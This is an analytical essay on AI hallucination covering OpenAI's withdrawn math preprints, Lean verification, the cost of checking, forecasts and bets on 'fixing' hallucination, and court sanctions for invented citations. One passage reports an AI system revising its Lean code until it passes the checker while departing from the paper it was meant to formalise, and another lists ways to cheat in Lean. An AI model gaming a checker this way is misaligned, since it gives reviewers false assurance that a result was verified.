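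A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify hypotheses. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

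Lean's kernel would reject a step broken by a sign error. Lean also tracks which results depend on which, so two more papers can't rely on a faulty lemma without anyone noticing.

Only about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and about 216 did not. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is worried about the results without one. According to Infobae, he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

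At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, or 2.4% counting the fourteen revised ones, but neither figure is an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the remaining manuscripts an expert has read closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, looked at thirty in his own area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Readers would then at least have known which manuscripts most urgently needed a second look.

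A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. In August, OpenAI had released a paper with ten earlier results, each with a formal proof. The kernel doesn't check citations, and experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

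### What Lean had verified

A Lean proof can differ from the paper it accompanies in its statement or its argument, and a difference in the statement is more dangerous. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who uses these numbers to state that a bank balance never goes negative will get a valid proof, even for overdrawn accounts. A statement whose hypotheses contradict each other has the same defect, because anything follows from a contradiction.

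There are also cruder ways to cheat in Lean. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing piece of proof and lets the file compile anyway, and a user can add the desired conclusion as an axiom. A program can detect both of these, but only someone who understands the intended statement can tell whether the formal one is wrong.

Differences in the argument are the subject of a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They begin with a school-level example. The claim is that

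x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

This is true, because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Their deliberately wrong proof factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the left side is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the wrong proof in Lean, and it instead returned a correct Lean proof with the correct factorisation. Anyone who saw only that the Lean file compiled might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

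They then examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had announced this solution, which isn't one of the 722 manuscripts, in September with a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m, using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it assumes more and proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper bounds an integral using one quantity, while the Lean code uses a different argument to reach a different bound, which involves a second quantity.

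Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. They trace the mismatches to the way an AI system produces such proofs. The system revises its Lean code, using the paper as a guide, until the kernel accepts it. This process doesn't reward staying close to the paper, and if the paper contains a mistake, the system can finish only by departing from it.

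How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader who cares only whether the theorem is true can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem and let the kernel check the proof, which is much less work than reading the paper. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in new work can't rely on the Lean code, because it proves something else.

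The study also includes a theorem that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the earlier impossibility proofs, it concerns the worst case, and a translator may be able to avoid some errors by flagging an ambiguous sentence and asking what it means. The practical difficulty is that comparing even two passages by hand was "delicate and highly time consuming".

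### When the checker is a model

Most answers that chatbots give cannot be formally proved, so developers often have a second model look for errors. Bowen Xu thinks this only moves the hallucination problem from the generator to the detector, because the detector must also generalise.

A learned detector can't guarantee anything, but it can still be useful. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the wrong claims but also blocks 5% of the right ones. Ten wrong claims and 855 right ones get through, so the error rate among the claims the reader sees falls from 10% to about 1.2%. A second detector with the same success rates would reduce it to about 0.1% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But two models trained on similar text could miss the same ten claims, in which case the second detector would only block more correct claims.

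A detector's verdict also needs checking when it rejects a result. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in OpenAI's release, and the reply described it as "a serious hallucination", as she recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). That reply might be a good reason to read the proof with suspicion, but it is also unchecked output from a language model.

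The better reply to Xu is that some checks aren't learned. Lean's kernel applies the same fixed rules to every proof, including one unlike any written before. Database lookups and tests that compare a program's output with a known answer also follow fixed rules. The checking program can still have bugs, and the database can still contain wrong entries, but these aren't failures of generalisation.

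Xu's objection applies again at the step where ordinary language is turned into something a program can check. A model usually picks out the claim to look up, writes the tests or translates the theorem into Lean, and it can get any of these wrong. But a person then has less to read, perhaps a ten-line statement instead of a hundred-page proof.

Learned detectors are also useful for finding possible errors that someone else can then check. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code, and it took about three minutes on each of the two passages. The researchers then compared the paper and the code themselves. In this process, a false alarm wastes only some of the researcher's time, but a mismatch that the model misses may stay hidden.

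### What checking costs

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what is left after paying for it:

net saving = time saved − time spent checking − expected cost of missed errors

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a briefing with 40 cited claims, but only two hours with a model's help, which saves eight hours. Suppose also that 5% of the model's claims are wrong, or two per briefing on average, and that each error the analyst misses takes four hours to fix later. These numbers are made up, as are the catch rates below.

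| Check | Minutes per claim | Errors caught | Time checking | Cost of missed errors | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 480 | 0 |
| Look up each source | 1 | 30% | 40 | 336 | 104 |
| Read the cited passage | 6 | 90% | 240 | 48 | 192 |
| Read the whole source | 12 | 99% | 480 | 5 | −5 |

All times are in minutes. Without checking, errors take up all the time the model saved. Reading every source in full does too. The best choice here is to read the cited passages.

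If a missed error wastes forty hours instead of four, every row shows a net loss of time: 240 minutes for reading the passages and 48 for reading the whole sources. The analyst would do better to write the briefing by hand, assuming they seldom make such errors themselves.

An automatic judge changes the checking time more than the risk of missed errors. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones, and the analyst reads the cited passage only for flagged claims. The analyst then has about four claims to check, and the time falls to 22 minutes. At four hours lost per missed error, the net saving rises to 410 minutes. But as many errors get through as when the analyst read every passage, and at forty hours lost per error the net saving is still slightly negative.

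For a single claim, a check is worth doing when

c < e × k × D

where c is the time the check takes and D is the cost of a missed error. Reading a passage takes 6 minutes and saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 240, or 10.8 minutes, on average. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check saves about 2 minutes, and the analyst should stop doing it. An average of 0.4 wrong claims per briefing will then go unnoticed, compared with 0.2 when the model was worse and the analyst read every passage. A user doesn't have to be lazy or overtrusting for a better model to let more errors through. It can happen when they weigh the costs correctly, and other people who rely on the briefing may not know that the checking has stopped.

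In mathematics, computers now do some of the checking. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model spent about 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17, about a fifth as long, formalising and verifying the result. Mathematicians still had to work to understand the paper, and for manuscripts without a Lean proof they also have to find the errors.

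### Whether people check

The limited evidence on ordinary users suggests that most rarely follow citations. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page contained an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. A link alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has looked at the source. The 1% figure doesn't measure how often people check important claims, because many of the searches were presumably trivial and people can check an answer without clicking that link.

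Citations may even make people less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with and without citations. Participants trusted the answers with citations more, even when the citations were chosen at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A vendor could therefore gain trust by adding links to every answer, while users miss as many errors as before or more. To show that its outputs meet this criterion, the vendor would have to plant known errors in realistic work and count how many its users catch.

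The quick corrections to OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that experts do check, but they have to choose what to read. The guide to the release runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the list of abstracts was overwhelming. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Such a proof can be checked in principle and may be correct, but if no one can follow it and it has no Lean version, any errors are likely to survive.

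Checking an output also requires access to it. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so outside mathematicians cannot yet look for mistakes.

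## How "reduced but not eliminated" is read as both proof and disproof

People who argue in public about hallucination rarely say what they would count as fixing it, so both sides can cite the same evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had "significantly fewer hallucinations" but that they "still occur". Someone who wants a lower error rate can read that as progress, while anyone who expects no fabrication at all will see an admission of failure.

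### One paper, two headlines

The same post ends with a list of misconceptions, one of which is that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI replies, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." But thirteen days later, Computerworld published *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws* (Swain, 2025), which said OpenAI had acknowledged that language models "will always produce hallucinations" and that better engineering can't solve this.

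Swain's claim has some basis, because the OpenAI preprint proves lower bounds on errors that hold even if the training text contains no mistakes. But those bounds are for base models, and Swain applied them to AI systems in general.

Swain states the main result as an error rate "at least twice" the rate at which a model misjudges whether a text is valid. The full inequality also subtracts two terms, and one of them, δ, is large when a model abstains much more often than its training text does. Without these terms, the formula can give an error rate of 95% or more for a program that always answers "I don't know", when the real rate is zero.

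The story also presents a letter-counting mistake as evidence. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The preprint uses the same example but adds that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters because it spells the word out first, so better engineering did remove this hallucination. Swain's list of causes also includes problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a message without the key. The preprint treats "I don't know" as a valid answer in that case.

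Swain attributes the sentence "ChatGPT also hallucinates" to the paper, but it comes from the blog post, which rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

The claim became broader as others repeated it. In the preprint it applied to base models, and in Computerworld it applied to large language models. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) cited Computerworld and extended the claim to all AI, saying it will never stop hallucinating. The library at Illinois Tech tells students that "we now know" hallucinations are inevitable, and lists both the preprint and the Computerworld story as references. Its advice to check facts when using generative AI is sound whether or not they are inevitable.

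Other readers focused on the optimistic half. In *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*, McKay wrote that the solution lies in how the field evaluates models, not in better technology. This reading relies on the "straightforward fix" proposed in the post, which is to penalise confident errors more than uncertainty. But new scoring rules only give developers a reason to adopt methods that reduce errors, and don't change a model by themselves.

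The sentence about abstaining is also a claim about what is possible. The preprint supports it with the program that has a database and a calculator, which is very different from a chatbot that answers questions about anything. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, and all four still answered too often at the higher penalties.

Some models abstain very well on narrow tasks. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tests 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. The share of names for which a model made up an answer ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The best model was gpt-5-nano, which did slightly better than the much larger GPT-5. This fits the remark in OpenAI's post that abstaining correctly can be easier for a small model, because a model with no ability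 in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. But small size isn't enough, since the worst model in the test was also small. Since every name was invented, a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score.

Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI preprint, argued in a talk both that pretrained models must hallucinate and that better scoring could eliminate hallucination. These claims are compatible because the first is about a base model and the second is about what developers do to it afterwards. Both sides can still quote the *Nature* version of the paper. Its abstract says that one-off facts "yield unavoidable errors", while its introduction denies that hallucination is "an inherent LLM deficiency".

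### "No longer hallucinating"

On 6 February 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating," as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026), he was defending the roughly $660 billion that technology companies planned to spend on data centres, much of it on Nvidia's chips.

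Taken literally, this was false. In the same month, Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment in which four leading models answered between 28% and 47% of SimpleQA's questions wrong. Products built on such models also invent things. Columbia Journalism Review examined AI-written timelines on the betting site Polymarket and found links to Associated Press articles that don't exist. One timeline had Pete Buttigieg leaving the 2028 presidential race in March 2026. In another, Josh Shapiro lost his re-election bid in July 2025 and then won it that September.

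Huang may not have meant it literally. Mishra (2026), in *Jim Cramer Says Google's Gemini Messes Up His Location*, reports that eleven days after the interview, the CNBC presenter Jim Cramer posted that Huang had told him "not that long ago" that about 90% of what AI produces is right. This is second-hand, and it is unclear what the 90% is a share of, but the figure is incompatible with the claim that hallucination has stopped.

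The Decoder considers a charitable reading, in which Huang meant that hallucinations had become rare enough to be barely noticeable. This would be a claim about error rates, and testing it would require a specific task and a maximum error rate. Being barely noticeable is also a poor standard, because hallucinations are plausible by definition. When Google's Gemini told Cramer he was from Rockport, Massachusetts, he noticed the error because he is from Philadelphia, but a stranger who asked the same question would probably have believed the answer.

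Huang made a similar case at a conference in May (Milken Institute, 2026). He said AI "in the last several months became useful" and credited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Running code exposes many of its mistakes, so AI could have become far more useful for programming without hallucinating any less.

The Decoder argues that if hallucination were solved, human review would be mostly unnecessary, and companies could automate legal advice, ship AI-written code straight to users and make medical diagnoses without a doctor. This test requires much more than an end to hallucination. A senior lawyer reviews a junior colleague's brief even if the junior has never invented a case, because the argument may be weak or the strategy wrong. Similarly, an AI system that never stated a falsehood could still choose a bad plan. The test can also be too easy to pass. A mathematician may be able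 to rely on a theorem that Lean has verified without reading the proof, even if the model invented several false steps while writing the proof.

A few lines earlier, The Decoder suggests more modestly that systems able to flag their own confidence reliably would already be "transformative", which is close to the abstention criterion. The short article therefore contains four standards: a literal one that Huang's claim fails, a looser one that he may have meant, and two that its author proposes.

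### Forecasts

Gordon Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* recounts an exchange on X in June 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, said he had already offered to bet $25,000. Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that is still wrong 20% of the time.

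If Marcus reported this correctly, the definition made the forecast much weaker than it had seemed, but also testable once somebody chose the questions and the tools. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right in its reasoning mode with web search, which is well within a 20% limit on errors. At default settings in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, apparently without search, it got 44% wrong. Whether Suleyman was right depends largely on whether a search engine counts as part of the model.

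Suleyman's more recent forecast sets a much higher standard. Now head of Microsoft AI, he told the Financial Times in early 2026 that most of the work of lawyers, accountants and other professionals would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" (reported in Mind Matters, 2026), which puts the deadline in 2027. The Decoder gives full automation of legal work as an example of what a solution would bring.

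Other optimists chose words that are hard to prove wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that within about two years the problem would be in a much better place. Crovitz, who co-runs NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up, a description that almost any improvement would fit. The former Google researcher in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024) took more of a risk by setting a deadline, though "solvable" is weaker than "solved". He also doubted that a complete solution would be good, because people want models to propose odd ideas.

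The sceptics' claims can be just as ambiguous. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is quoted in the headline of an Associated Press story, O'Brien's *Tech experts are starting to doubt...* (2023), as saying "This isn't fixable". She went on to say that the problem is "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". People usually quote only the first sentence, but a company could in principle remove the mismatch described in the second by offering the technology for fewer purposes.

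Marcus has made a narrow claim about pure scaling and a broader one about language models. His main claim in 2022, according to a comment on Astral Codex Ten that he apparently wrote, was that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that GPT-5 "didn't solve hallucinations" and that language models "still aren't reliable". GPT-5 is not a product of pure scaling, because OpenAI also trained it to reason and gave it tools. If a later system of this kind solved hallucination, it would disprove the broad claim but not the narrow one, because the solution wouldn't have come from scaling alone.

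Surveys of experts have the same trouble with definitions. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for a 2025 report, about 60% of respondents doubted that the factuality problem would soon be solved. This is good evidence that researchers are pessimistic, but it doesn't show whether they took "solved" to mean one error in a hundred or none at all.

### Bets and markets

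People who make a bet have to write down what would count as winning. On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed on a bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

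Two of the tasks set different standards for hallucination. Legal briefs must be cogent and persuasive "without hallucinating any cases", while biographies and obituaries must be free of "obvious hallucinations" that reliable sources don't support. A filter that checks every citation against a court database would meet the ban on invented cases, even if the brief misstated what the cases held. The standard for biographies and obituaries covers falsehoods of every kind, but only if they are obvious enough for an evaluator to notice.

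The legal clause also doesn't specify how many briefs the judges should read, and the number matters a great deal. Suppose each citation has a 1% chance of being invented and a brief contains 30 of them. If the errors are independent, one brief is clean with probability

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

If each citation has a 99% chance of being real, the chance that all 600 citations in twenty briefs are real is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The same system would probably pass a test on one brief and almost certainly fail a test on twenty. For another task, translating proofs into formal language, a footnote to the bet does suggest a threshold of 20 successes on 20 papers. Even that perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 14%.

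We may learn little about hallucination from the outcome of the bet. Three of the ten tasks are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI did the other seven perfectly but failed at these, Marcus would win even though its legal briefs contained no invented cases.

Traders on the prediction market site Manifold have bet on whether hallucination will be fixed. In *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, they put the chance at 8% in early November 2025. In *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, they lowered it from 58% in November 2024 to 40% in February 2026, although models improved in the meantime.

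The price is hard to interpret because the meaning of "fixed" changed during the discussion. The creator of both markets first wrote that the answer would be No if he could copy a prompt from somebody else and get a hallucination. A trader objected that this was far too strict, since some such prompt would circulate long after ordinary users had stopped running into errors. The creator then proposed to answer Yes if a reputable article reported a reduction of 95% or more. A system could easily meet both the condition for No and the condition for Yes, by hallucinating 95% less often but still doing so on one well-known prompt. When traders asked what he meant by a language model, he decided that the whole product counts, including web search and citations.

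Unlike a limit on errors, a reduction target allows more errors when the starting rate is higher. A 95% reduction would leave a hallucination rate of 1% if the old model hallucinated on 20% of a set of questions, and 3% if it hallucinated on 60%. On another forecasting site, Metaculus, *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) set a lower bar, a fivefold reduction from GPT-4 by the end of June 2025. Forecasters gave this an 80% chance in December 2024, but their estimate had fallen to 10% by the end. The question resolved as No a few weeks before GPT-5 came out, and would have done so even if hallucinations had fallen fourfold.

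The traders proposed better definitions. One suggested a limit of about 3% wrong answers on SimpleQA, with the model required to attempt more than half of the questions. The second condition is useful because it stops a model from passing by declining nearly every question. But about 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are wrong, so a perfect system that attempted every question might fail.

Another trader compared two imaginary systems. The first is right 80% of the time and wrong 0.1%, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The second is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. He preferred the first. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, the first scores higher when

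0.80 − 0.001L > 0.99 − 0.01L

which means L must be above about 21. His preference therefore makes sense if a wrong answer does at least 21 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A second trader replied that a system which declined a fifth of all questions would be of little use. The two may not have disagreed about hallucination at all, only about what an error costs.

### A demand about how the answer came about

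Some sceptics would not accept any error rate as a fix. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth. They argue that language models produce human-like text without concern for truth, so the true sentences are bullshit as much as the false ones. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

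This amounts to a fifth criterion, which concerns how a system produces its answers. It must say things because they are true. A model that was right 999 times out of 1,000 without meeting this criterion would still fail on all 1,000 answers.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view without the philosophy. He wrote in 2023 that hallucination is in a sense all that language models do, because they always generate text in the same way. But he didn't conclude that nothing can be done. He added that people want an assistant not to hallucinate, and that an assistant is a larger system than the language model inside it.

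The usual reply is that people can judge reliability by behaviour. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth either, but people accept it because it gives the right answers. A lawyer who relies on a list of precedents needs to know whether the cases exist. If every item on the list counts as a hallucination, including the eight real cases, the lawyer needs another word for the invented one and still has the same practical problem.

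That seems right but incomplete, because how a model produces its answers is also evidence of how it will behave in cases nobody has tested. If a model has only learned what sounds right, a good record on well-known topics is weak evidence of its accuracy on obscure ones, where a false answer can sound just as plausible as the true one. People trust a calculator on sums that no one has ever typed in because engineers understand how it works. There is much less of this kind of assurance for language models.

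It also isn't clear that the process ignores truth. OpenAI's preprint cites research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was correct, and Nguyen and colleagues' classifier used such activity to decide when a model should abstain. Defenders of the bullshit view can answer that a model may carry information about truth without caring about it. They may well be right, but if so, better answers won't settle the dispute.

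A related argument is that hallucination results from how language models are designed. The Decoder calls it a byproduct of their "probability-based architecture". Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that small errors compound as a model writes one word after another, so only a major redesign could help. Many people have taken the OpenAI paper as support for this view, but the paper says its analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on transformers, the type of neural network behind most current models. It points out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

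The errors in the theorem come from matching the distribution of text with incomplete knowledge, not from writing one word at a time. A model that wrote whole documents in a single step, if trained to match the probabilities of ordinary text, would still have to spread its guesses over 365 possible birthdays for a person it had never read about, and nearly all of those guesses would be wrong. A program that prints one word after another can avoid errors entirely by copying its answers from a correct database.

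The *Nature* version gives next-word prediction more prominence, and in its abstract Kalai and colleagues blame next-word prediction for rewarding guesses. But they define it as writing the probability of a text as a product of the probabilities of its words, which is possible for any distribution over texts. Sceptics therefore can't use the result against autocomplete in particular, because it also applies to any new architecture that others hope will cure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues do allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

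### The claims against the four criteria

The table takes five well-known claims and asks whether each is right when "fixed" means one of the four things it could mean.

| Claim | No fabrication | Low enough error rate | Reliable abstention | Outputs that can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is "no longer hallucinating" (Huang, 2026) | False | Undecided without a task and a limit | False | False for most answers |
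| "Largely eliminated by 2025" (Suleyman, 2023) | False | At a 20% limit, true on SimpleQA with search and false without | False | False for most answers |
| "Mathematically inevitable" (Swain) | False of closed systems, undecided for a general assistant | False | False | False |
| Not inevitable, because models can abstain (OpenAI) | True, at a cost in coverage | True, at a cost in coverage | Undecided for general chatbots | Undecided |
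| "This isn't fixable" (Bender, 2023) | False of closed systems, undecided for a general assistant | False for some tasks | Undecided | False where a program can do the checking |

Swain's row has so many "false" entries because the claim is mathematical. No theorem prevents a finished system from reaching a low error rate, abstaining well or supplying a proof that a program can verify. Whether companies will manage to do these things is a separate question. OpenAI's row is favourable for a similar reason, since a claim that something is possible is easy to satisfy.

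People on both sides have changed their standard for what counts as a fix. According to Marcus, Suleyman's "largely eliminated" allowed one wrong answer in five. OpenAI says in its post that some models reach "near 100% accuracy" on SimpleQA "and thereby eliminate hallucinations", but 99% accuracy on its 4,326 questions could still leave 43 false answers. Sceptics who objected to Huang started with whether models ever hallucinate and ended with whether doctors are still necessary. One Manifold trader called hallucinations "part of LLMs" but would have bet on a reasoning model that doesn't hallucinate by 2028, although today's reasoning models are also language models.

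Each side could say in advance what would change its mind. Someone who shares Huang's view could name a task and an error limit, let critics choose the questions, and give up the claim if an independent count exceeded the limit. OpenAI's diagnosis would be in doubt if the main leaderboards penalized errors, developers trained their models for the new scores, and the models still answered when their confidence was far below the stated thresholds.

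A general assistant would be evidence against the claim that hallucination can't be fixed if it answered most of the questions people really ask, say 80%, and fabricated nothing in a very large sample. After 30,000 independent answers without a fabrication, its rate would probably be below 1 in 10,000. No number of tests could show that the rate is zero, so a sceptic who insists on zero could always refuse to concede, and should say so at the start. Marcus's narrow claim would fail only if somebody solved hallucination by adding data alone, which no company seems to be trying. His bet with Brundage is a fairer test of the broad claim, if the judges agree on how many briefs they will read.

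Hicks, Humphries and Slater would need evidence about the inside of a model to change their minds. For example, researchers might show that changing a model's internal estimate of whether a sentence is true reliably changes whether the model asserts it. People who call every output a hallucination by definition have made no prediction, so no evidence could count against their claim.

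## What high-stakes use requires

How reliable a system has to be depends on the cost of its errors. Suppose a nurse asks a language model for a drug dose that would take a minute to look up. A right answer saves that minute. A wrong one costs 999 minutes of extra care, or about 17 hours, averaged over cases where nothing happens and cases where the patient comes to serious harm. The error penalty L is 999, so by the threshold rule the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above

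t = 999 / (1 + 999) = 99.9%

In a pub quiz, where L might be 0.5, the threshold is only about 33%. The table gives the average gain from answering, counting a right answer as 1.

| Chance of being right | Quiz question, L = 0.5 | Drug dose, L = 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | −399 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −9 |
| 99.95% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is right 99 times in 100 would win most quizzes, but a nurse who used it for doses would lose nine minutes per question on average. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99.9% accurate takes about 3,000 independent answers without an error.

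All this assumes that declining to answer costs nothing, because the nurse can look up the dose. In an emergency with no reference book to hand, a delay does harm too. If declining costs A, the model should answer when

p > (L − A) / (1 + L)

With L at 999 and A at 99, the threshold falls to 90%. High-stakes use therefore requires a very cautious model only if the user has a better source to turn to.

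### What one error rate hides

The penalty for a wrong dose averages over very different errors. The direction of an error can matter as well as its size. In the lift example from Kalai and colleagues, a sign that overstates the lift's capacity is dangerous, while one that understates it only makes some people wait.

The cost of an error also depends on whether anyone catches it in time. Let d be the share of wrong answers that somebody catches, c the cost of dealing with a caught error, h the harm from one that gets through, and g the gain from a right answer. Then

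L = (d × c + (1 − d) × h) / g

Suppose a pharmacist reviews every prescription anyway, catches 99% of wrong doses, and takes five minutes to correct each one caught. If h is 999 minutes and g is one minute, the review lowers L from 999 to about 15 and the threshold from 99.9% to about 94%, because the model's errors do less harm even though the model hasn't improved.

Being able to reverse an error lowers h. If a patient takes one tablet too many and the ward staff notice the next morning, the doctor may be able to correct the dose before it does any harm, but an injection can't be taken back.

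Two systems with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in safety. A pharmacist will stop nearly all of one system's wrong doses if they are a hundred times too high. If the other system's wrong doses are 40% too high, each error may do less harm, but far more will reach patients.

### Court filings

Courts decide whether a lawyer broke the rules by judging the document the lawyer filed, regardless of the hallucination rate of the tool behind it. One of the fullest explanations is in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. A lawyer had signed a brief for three people appealing the refusal of their asylum claims. The brief cited two cases that don't exist and attributed quotations to two real opinions that don't contain them. The government's lawyers didn't point out these errors. An unlicensed law graduate had written the brief, and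 no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

The lawyer and a colleague who argued the appeal blamed typing or copying errors, and only later conceded that AI was probably the source. The court suspended both from practising before it for six months and, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, ordered each to pay $2,500. It penalized them even though their clients had won the appeal.

The court held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whether it came from a machine or the lawyer's own "natural intelligence". So a lawyer who files a false citation cannot defend it by showing that the tool invents only one in a million. The court allowed for minor typographical errors, and said it might have imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had promptly admitted what happened.

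The Ninth Circuit also rejected definitions of hallucination that cover only invented cases and quotations. Under such a definition, a tool that answered every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, would be free of hallucinations. The court thought that misdescriptions of real cases could be more dangerous in the long run because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. A lawyer's duty therefore includes reading the real cases as well as removing every invented one.

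Citing even one invented case can break the rules, but the judge has discretion over the penalty. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing a single invented case, but imposed no sanction (Greenberg Traurig, *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse*, 2026). A federal judge in California was stricter, saying that even a single instance of submitting fake citations warrants sanctions (Mealey's, *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations*, 2026).

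At the other extreme, the client can lose the case. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them in reply to the court's demand for an explanation. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

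### What the court records count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. On 10 October 2026, the list had 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill. It had 1,455 worldwide on 17 May, which suggests that the 1,598 "US cases" Voss reported in June were in fact the worldwide total. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

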